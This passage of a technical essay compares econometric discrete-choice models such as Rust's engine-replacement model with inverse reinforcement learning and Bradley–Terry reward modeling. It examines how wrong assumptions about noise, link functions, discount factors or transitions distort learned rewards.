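If the randomness was taste, the right costs are c = 2.20 and R = 3.65. The value of owning a fresh machine then drops from −13.43 to −17.27, because the program disregards everything the owner used to respond to, such as a sudden fault or a supplier who is out of stock. This loss of 3.84 units exceeds the price of a replacement. If the randomness was error and the owner expected to choose perfectly, the right costs are c = 2.20 and R = 4.17. The program then raises the value from −20.66 to −19.78, because it makes no mistakes. If a replacement costs $10,000, delegating to the program loses the owner about $10,500 in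 the first case and gains about $2,100 in the second, although both models fit the recorded choices perfectly.

If the shocks are tastes, the recovered reward is only an action's average payoff, and the person's real payoff also includes things the reward function leaves out. The recovered reward is the whole payoff if the shocks are errors, and acting differently from the person can then be an improvement.

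Behaviour alone cannot settle whether unexpected choices are responses to shocks or errors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report a result by Armstrong and Mindermann about algorithms that learn the reward and the behavioural model together from a single stream of behaviour. If such an algorithm prefers simple explanations, it always has degenerate solutions that fit the data but fail to solve the problem. Other evidence is needed, such as a repair log. If the log showed that most early replacements followed a breakdown, they would look like responses to shocks and not like errors.

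### Does the entropy argument justify logit?

Ziebart's derivation starts from summary statistics called features, such as the number of replacements and the miles on the engine, rather than from a bonus. Ziebart looks for a policy whose expected discounted feature totals match those in the records. Usually many policies do, so he uses the principle of maximum entropy to choose the most random one, on the grounds that this assumes least beyond the data. Gleave and Toyer show that the solution is the Boltzmann rule with the log-sum continuation value. The multipliers on the matching constraints are the reward weights, so Zurcher's replacement cost would appear as the multiplier on the number of replacements.

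How much the entropy principle contributes depends on the number of features. The two-state machine has two replacement probabilities, and two features (replacements and periods spent running a worn machine) already determine them. In the bus model with straight-line costs, two features leave 88 of the 90 probabilities undetermined. The principle determines them by imposing the same 88 restrictions as a logistic F, so a researcher who doubts those restrictions in Rust's model has the same reason to doubt them here.

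The formal defence of the principle uses a game in which a forecaster announces action probabilities and an opponent then chooses the true behaviour, subject to matching the features. The forecaster's loss is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the action that occurs. Gleave and Toyer note that the maximum entropy forecast has the smallest expected loss in the worst case. This supports logit as a cautious forecast for someone who knows only those features and cares about log loss.

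A different measure of uncertainty leads to a different choice rule. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) replaces the probability inside the logarithm with a more general function of it, and derives a new closed-form policy and a worst-case guarantee for a correspondingly generalized loss. Every shock distribution also has its own entropy, which is the average shock of the chosen option. For normal shocks with the logistic variance, this entropy is 0.318 at a replacement probability of 0.1 and 0.724 at 0.5, compared with 0.325 and 0.693 for Gumbel shocks. Maximizing the normal version gives probit. Choosing the usual entropy is thus equivalent to choosing Gumbel shocks, so the maximum entropy principle is not independent evidence for them.

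The guarantee also covers only behaviour whose feature totals match the recorded ones. A new tax or road changes those totals, so the guarantee does not cover counterfactuals, which are the main reason to want a reward function.

### Ratings and the link function

Companies that train language models often learn rewards from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A human rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A reward model then gives each answer a score r, usually by fitting the Bradley–Terry model,

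P(A preferred to B) = Λ(r_A − r_B),

where Λ is the logistic curve. This is logit with two options. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, spells out the connection: the rater adds a shock to the score of each answer and picks the higher total, so the function that turns score differences into probabilities is the distribution of the difference between the two shocks. Machine learning researchers call it the link function, and economists call it F.

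*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the general case, in which F is any increasing function with F(t) = 1 − F(−t). This equation means that swapping the two answers swaps their probabilities, and it holds if the two shocks are exchangeable. A rater's choice has no later consequences, so F only converts probabilities into score differences, as in a static choice model.

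One advantage of comparisons over Zurcher's records is that score differences add up. The gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Suppose raters prefer A to B, and B to C, each with probability 0.9. Under Bradley–Terry, each gap is ln 9, so the odds of 9 to 1 multiply to 81 to 1, and raters should prefer A to C with probability 81/82, or 0.988. With a normal link, each gap is 1.28 standard deviations, so the gap between A and C is 2.56 and the probability is 0.995.

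#### What triples can test

If the link function F is unrestricted, the probability of choosing A over C could be anything between 0.9 and 1. A probability below 0.9 would rule out every F, since a larger score difference can't lead to a lower probability. A probability above 0.9 fits some F but can still be evidence against a particular one.

Distinguishing logit from the normal link takes a lot of data. Even if the two probabilities of 0.9 were known exactly, a standard 5 per cent test would need about 1,500 comparisons of A with C to have an 80 per cent chance of telling 0.988 from 0.995. The test needs even more data when the known probabilities are closer to 0.5. If both were 0.7, the predictions would be 0.845 and 0.853, and the test would need about 16,000 comparisons.

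Many triples together can measure F at several points, as well as test a guess about it. Suppose researchers find a ladder of answers in which raters prefer each answer to the next with probability 0.6. Equal probabilities mean equal gaps whatever F is, so the steps are equal. Comparing answers two, three or ten steps apart then gives the value of F at two, three or ten times the same distance. At ten steps, logit predicts 0.983 and the normal link 0.994. The ladder serves the same purpose as the dealer's vouchers, but its unit is one step instead of a dollar.

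Kallus proves a general version. If a set of scores and a link function fit the comparisons, then applying an increasing function to the score differences and adjusting the link to compensate would fit each pair equally well. But the new differences must still add up across triples, so the A–B and B–C differences must sum to the A–C difference. If the triples are varied enough, only multiplication by a constant preserves these sums. The comparisons then determine the scores up to an additive constant for each question and a unit shared by all questions. Without that variety, an unknown link leaves the sizes of the score differences uncertain.

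When comparisons do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted scores also depend on which pairs the raters saw. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that fitting the model finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. If the true link is normal and the three pairs in the example appear equally often, the fit predicts 0.906 for each neighbouring pair and 0.989 for A over C, and all three are wrong. If raters never compare A with C, the fit matches the neighbouring pairs exactly and predicts 0.988 for A over C.

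All these tests assume that every rater has the same scores. Suppose instead that each rater's preferences are fixed but differ from other raters', so that nine in ten prefer A to B and nine in ten prefer B to C. If different people dissent in the two cases, the share that prefers A to C can be as low as 0.8, which no common link function allows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a score fitted to pooled comparisons from such a group is the result of an aggregation rule, which depends on how the data were sampled and fitted, rather than any one person's utility. A failed triple may therefore be evidence of mixed opinions rather than a wrong F. Asking the same raters about the same pairs more than once would help separate the two, because raters with fixed opinions would repeat their answers, while raters whose shocks are redrawn each time often would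 not.

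## What happens to a learned reward when the assumed noise is wrong?

Apart from disagreement among raters, people may depart from the Boltzmann rule because they have false beliefs about their situation, care too little about the future, or face shocks of a different shape. Early experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021) used simulated people with known biases, in randomly generated decision problems and a driving task. Assuming that these people were Boltzmann rational made the inferred rewards much worse. A learner that modeled the right kind of bias but the wrong amount, such as too much short-sightedness, often did much better than the Boltzmann learner. Later work has tried to establish more generally which errors do harm and how much.

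### Errors that leave the answer intact

Skalse and Abate (2023) describe the problem with two functions, f and g. The learner's model f turns a reward function into a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state, while g describes how the person really turns rewards into behaviour. If the true reward is R*, the learner sees the policy g(R*) and infers a reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*). For the two-state machine, f might be Rust's model with Gumbel shocks and g the same model with normal shocks.

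The learner is robust to this error if R_H is equivalent to R* for every possible R*. The definition also requires that inequivalent rewards never produce the same policy under f, and that f can produce every policy that g can. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. Under the weaker one, the two rewards must have the same optimal policies. Under the stronger one, they must rank all policies in the same order, which matters when a program can't reach the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones.

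| What the learner assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rule applied to optimal values | Any behaviour in which the best action is the most likely one | A wrong temperature |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong temperature, and other errors that have no simple description | A wrong temperature |
| Perfect optimality | None | None |

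Under the Boltzmann rule, an action with a higher value has a higher probability, so the learner always infers that the most frequent action is the best one. The learner therefore identifies the optimal policies correctly if the person takes the best action most often in every state, but it mistakes an inferior action for the best one in any state where the person takes that action most often.

The ranking of all policies is harder to preserve. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies alike only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between possible next states without changing its expected value. Shaping and moving reward don't affect Boltzmann probabilities, and multiplying the reward by k has the same effect as dividing the temperature by k. The learner therefore gets the ranking right only if the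 person follows the Boltzmann rule at some temperature.

A learner that assumes perfect optimality takes every action it sees to be one of the best available. If it watches the owner who replaces 10 per cent of low-wear machines and half of the worn ones, it sees both actions in both states. It therefore concludes that the two actions are equally good in both states, which is possible only if the running cost c and the replacement cost R are both zero.

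### Where a wrong shock distribution fits in

These 2023 results apply to errors in the assumed shape of the noise. Suppose a person's shocks are independent draws from one distribution for every action, and the person expects no shocks in later periods. The best action is then the most likely one whatever the distribution is, so a learner that applies the Boltzmann rule to optimal values still finds the right optimal policies. With two actions, the shock difference only needs to have a median of zero. However, the learner will generally get the ranking of all policies wrong unless the shocks happen to produce the Boltzmann rule.

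If the person does expect future shocks, as in Rust's model, even the policies that are optimal for the learned reward may be wrong. Suppose the owner of the two-state machine expects Gumbel shocks and replaces 10 per cent of the low-wear machines and 45 per cent of the worn ones. The true costs are then c = 2.00 and R = 3.55. For the earlier program, which takes over the decisions and can't see the shocks, replacing every worn machine means paying R every second period. This costs R/0.19 from the first replacement onwards, while never replacing costs 10c. Replacement is therefore better if R is below 1.9c, which is 3.79 here.

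The learner that applies the Boltzmann rule to optimal values infers c = 2.00 but R = 3.99, and under these costs the program should keep worn machines forever. At the true costs, that policy raises the discounted cost of owning a worn machine from 18.7 units to 20.0. The learner correctly assumed a Gumbel distribution, and its only mistake was about what the owner expected.

Suppose instead that the learner uses maximum causal entropy and the owner's shocks are normal with the logistic variance. For replacement probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, the true R/c is 1.653 and the learner infers 1.659. The two rewards disagree only about policies that are almost tied, such as when one policy saves a replacement but runs a worn machine for 1.656 more periods than the other. By the strict standard, this still counts as a failure to preserve the ranking. Skalse and Abate acknowledged that a yes-or-no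 standard doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones, and proposed measuring distances instead.

### How large can the error be?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. They remove the parts of each reward that don't affect any comparison between policies, such as potential shaping, rescale what remains to length 1, and take half the ordinary distance between the two results. A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies alike, and 1 that they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are close to 0.5. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward instead of the other loses little even in the worst case, relative to the difference in value between the best and worst policies.

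With this measure, a learner is ε-robust if its reward is never further than ε from the true one. Skalse and Abate ask when a model stays ε-robust if the person's policy may differ from the model's prediction by up to a small amount δ. This holds if and only if any two rewards more than ε apart produce policies more than δ apart. Otherwise, a person with one of two distant rewards could, by a tiny deviation, behave exactly as the model predicts for the other.

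No continuous model meets this condition for any ε below 1 and any positive δ, and both Boltzmann models are continuous. For example, suppose wear does not affect reward, and each replacement gives one owner a reward of −0.01 units and another a reward of 0.01 units. Their rewards are opposites, so the distance between them is 1. Yet under logit, the first owner replaces 49.75 per cent of the time and the second 50.25 per cent. A test at the 5 per cent significance level would need about 78,000 observations for an 80 per cent chance of telling them apart.

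Excluding very small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because a reward function can be large and still have almost no effect on choice. For instance, adding large amounts to both owners' rewards by potential shaping changes neither the behaviour nor the distance between the rewards.

This worst case may matter little. An owner who always replaced when never replacing was better would lose 0.01 units each time and only 0.1 units in total, while the shock difference has a standard deviation of 1.8. The loss looks very large on the scale from 0 to 1 because the measure rescales even a nearly indifferent person's reward to length 1. That rescaling is appropriate if the noise is error and the small preference is all the person cares about, but less so if the shocks are real tastes.

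#### Wrong discount factors and wrong transitions

Skalse and Abate found the same sensitivity to two other assumptions, one of which is the discount factor. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.91 can go from state A to state C directly or through state B. Adding 0.91x to the reward for going from A to B and subtracting x from the reward for going from B to C doesn't change this person's behaviour, because the two changes cancel. At a discount factor of 0.90, the route through B gains 0.01x. Since x can be any positive or negative number, it can make either route look better. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the learned reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, provided that actions affect the next state.

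The same holds for an error about the transition probabilities. For example, on a slippery grid, the action "right" might move an agent right, up and right, or down and right, each with probability one third, with the other actions slipping in the same way. One reward function gives +1 for any move to the right and −1 for any move to the left. Another gives −1 for a straight move to the right and +2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On this grid, both give an average of +1 for choosing "right", −1 for "left" and 0 for "up" or "down", so they produce the same behaviour. If the agent never slips, the first gives a higher reward for "right" and the second for "left".

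Both examples use rewards that few people would propose. One has huge payments that cancel, and the other has a bonus for diagonal moves. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid these results, but that the restriction must not exclude the true reward.

#### The distance for a wrong shock distribution

The sensitivity theorem concerns the worst of all small deviations, which may be different for each reward. A wrong shock distribution is one particular deviation, with the same F in every state, so we can't use the theorem to work out how much damage it does. For the two-state machine with replacement probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, we can calculate the distance directly.

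| Two explanations of the same choices | R/c under each | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel shocks; normal shocks | 1.66; 1.65 | 0.002 |
| Expected Gumbel shocks; noise that the owner doesn't expect | 1.66; 1.90 | 0.07 |
| The two extremes for shock distributions with a median of zero | 1.45; 1.81 | 0.13 |
| The two extremes for shock distributions with a mean of zero | c near 0, with R near −1.39 or +1.39 | Close to 1 |

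The shape of F makes little difference as long as its median is zero. R is then always below 1.9c, so the best policy for a program without access to the shocks is to replace every worn machine and keep every fresh one. The choices determine that policy even though they leave c very uncertain. Without the median restriction, two rewards that fit equally well can rank the policies in nearly opposite orders.

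### When the error shrinks with the mistake

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give a more optimistic result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward by parameters θ and measure the error in the learned reward as the squared distance between the learned and true parameters. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and assumed action probabilities.

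They first show that when actions vary continuously, for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model but for whom the squared error in the learned reward is more than half the largest possible. The recorded actions are even the most likely ones for that person.

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The reward parameter θ is also between 0 and 1, and larger values favour larger numbers. The learner assumes the person follows the Boltzmann rule, sees a single choice at the very top of the range, and infers that θ is close to 1. But the person deviates from that rule when θ is almost 0. They are then a billion times more likely than the rule predicts to pick a number in a tiny window around the observed choice, so θ could really be close to 0.

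If the window is 10⁻¹² wide, the person's choice falls in it only about three times in 10,000, so the divergence from the Boltzmann rule is tiny. The example is also contrived, because the recorded choice is "most likely" only in the sense that it has the highest probability density, and the person would almost never make it. Hong and colleagues agree that such cases are unlikely in practice.

#### The bound

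The positive result requires strong log-concavity. Roughly, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least some constant k > 0. Then

average squared error ≤ (2/k) × D,

where D is the divergence at the true reward, averaged over the states that the person visits.

With unlimited data, the learner picks the parameters with the highest average log-likelihood. At the true parameters, the average log-likelihood is exactly D below that of a perfect prediction of the person's choice probabilities. No parameters can do better than that prediction, so the average log-likelihood at the true parameters is at most D below the learner's maximum. If the true parameters are a distance d from the learned ones, the curvature makes their average log-likelihood at least kd²/2 lower. So kd²/2 is at most D, which is the bound.

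The squared error is at most proportional to D, so the error can grow with the square root of D. For small departures from Gumbel shocks, Christensen and Connault's bounds also widen with the square root of the radius. In both cases, an additional mistake of a given size has the largest effect when the assumed noise is close to correct.

The constant k matters as much as D. For a single logit choice between two options, with the value gap as the unknown parameter, k can be no larger than p(1 − p), where p is the choice probability. So k is at most 0.25, and it is almost zero when one option is rarely chosen.

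| Probability of the rarer option | Divergence D | Error in the value gap | Largest error the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0008 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 2.46 | 4.1 |

The logit model fits the person's behaviour equally well in both cases, but the error is more than six times as large for the rarer choice. This problem made the bounds on Zurcher's costs so wide, and it also affects a reward learner that relies on demonstrations in which people almost never do certain things.

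Log-concavity can also fail in simple settings. Hong and colleagues give an example on a nine-cell grid where going up is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4, stops being the best between 4 and 6, and is the best again between 6 and 10.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues never establish whether log-concavity holds in typical cases, and that they assume only one reward fits the data best. Their main objection is to how Hong and colleagues measure error, which explains why the two papers reach such different conclusions. The owner who pays 0.01 units and the owner who receives 0.01 units differ by only 0.02 in their parameter. Hong and colleagues count this as a negligible error, while Skalse and Abate count it as the largest possible error because the two owners want opposite things.

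#### The experiments

Hong and colleagues tested their result in simulations and with data from ten people. In the simulations, an agent on an 8-by-4 grid could walk to a distant goal with a reward of 3 or stop at a nearby waypoint with a reward of 1. Lava squares trapped the agent with no reward, and 30 per cent of moves went in the wrong direction. The learner inferred the reward at the goal, choosing among 64 possible values between 1 and 4. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated the chance of slipping, and so headed for the goal too readily, or discounted the future too heavily and stopped at the waypoint. On all three versions of the grid, small divergences came with small errors in the inferred reward, and the errors grew less than in proportion to the divergence.

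The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 32 possible values, using 10,000 observations at a time. Some demonstrators misjudged the power of the engines, and others had not finished learning the game.

For the test with human data, the ten people played a version of the game with a few discrete actions. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate these games and treated it as the true human behaviour. They then gave the learner a series of models of the player, ranging from near-optimal to the imitation policy itself. The error in the inferred position of the pad shrank as the model got closer to the imitation policy.

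These results are encouraging but cover a narrow range of problems. Each task had one unknown number, so the learner could not trade one part of the reward off against another. Hong and colleagues show the sizes of the errors only in plots. In the grid simulations, the demonstrators followed the Boltzmann rule but computed their values from false beliefs or with the wrong discount factor, so these simulations tested mistaken beliefs and short-sightedness, not a different shape of noise. Only the human data included the noise in people's real choices.

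The theoretical guarantee is also much weaker than one would expect from the plots. When the true discount factor is 0.98 and the assumed one is 0.97, the bound that Hong and colleagues derive for this kind of error shows only that the divergence on their grid is at most about 670, and even a divergence of 1 would be a very poor fit.

### Preference data and the link function

A reward model that learns from comparisons might still rank answers correctly with the wrong link function, because any increasing link gives the better answer a probability above one half. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) allows a general comparison function instead of a fixed logistic one, and studies how much reward is lost by choosing the action with the highest estimated reward. The analysis uses a condition on how clear people's preferences are, since an imperfect estimate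 can still lead to the right choice.

A wrong link can reverse the ranking of two answers that raters never compared directly. Suppose the true link is normal and scores are measured in standard deviations of the shock difference. Raters compare answer A with C, B with D, and D with C. A scores 2.3 higher than C. B scores 1.2 higher than D, and D scores 1.2 higher than C, so B scores 2.4 higher than C and 0.1 higher than A.

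They prefer A to C with probability 0.989, which the Bradley–Terry model converts into a reward gap of 4.52. They prefer B to D, and D to C, with probability 0.885 each, which gives two gaps of 2.04, or 4.08 in total between B and C. The reward model fits all three comparisons perfectly and still wrongly ranks A above B. More comparisons of the same three pairs would not correct the mistake, but comparing A with B directly would help expose it.

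The reversal happens because logit stretches large gaps relative to small ones when the true link is normal. Rater inattention shrinks large gaps relative to small ones. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters whose labels reflect only the information they attended to, while the learner fits a logistic model as if the labels reflected their full judgement. For illustration, suppose raters answer one comparison in ten at random. A preference that would be 99 per cent with full attention becomes 94.1 per cent, and the inferred gap shrinks from 4.60 to 2.77, a fall of 40 per cent. A 60 per cent preference becomes 59 per cent, and its gap shrinks by only 10 per cent. If raters pay less attention to long answers than to short ones, the distortion also varies with length.

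*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies what reward function Bradley–Terry training learns from noise-free preferences, where the preferred answer always has the higher underlying reward. If the scores can grow without limit, the model has no best fit to such data, because doubling every gap between scores always makes the observed preferences more probable. The size of the learned gaps must then come from limits on the model or its training, since the labels show only which answer is better. The sampling procedure determines which pairs the training emphasises.

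### The same quantities are fragile in economics

A learned reward has the same problem of units as Zurcher's welfare gain. For the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy learners, the only errors that preserve the ranking of policies are errors in the reward's unit. The unit matters when a program has to weigh the learned reward against something with its own units, such as money or a safety limit.

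Predictions for new environments are fragile in both fields, but economists' restrictions on payoffs make them less so. In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate study a program that learns a reward under one set of transition probabilities and uses it under another. They show that two rewards that fit the data equally well can be at a distance of 1 in the new environment, even when the model of behaviour is right. Norets and Tang's predictions for the simulated buses held up under a change in monthly mileage because their linear cost function rules out the strange rewards behind Skalse and Abate's result.

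Skalse and Abate work out reward learning's version of the identified set, which contains all rewards that produce a given policy, and the largest distance between any two of them. For both Boltzmann models, this distance is 0 as long as the environment stays the same, so the ambiguity is harmless. For a learner that assumes optimality, it is generally greater than 0. Unlike Norets and Tang, Skalse and Abate hold the model of behaviour fixed, so their sets include every reward that fits under one kind of noise but leave out those that fit only under another.

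One could combine the two approaches by reporting the largest distance between rewards that fit the data under any noise distribution in some class. For the two-state machine and distributions with a median of zero, that distance is 0.13. It would be hard to compute for large problems, since Norets and Tang's linear programs searched over only two cost parameters and the Google Maps reward function has hundreds of millions. With comparison data, it may be easier to estimate the link function itself from varied triples, as Kallus's result allows.
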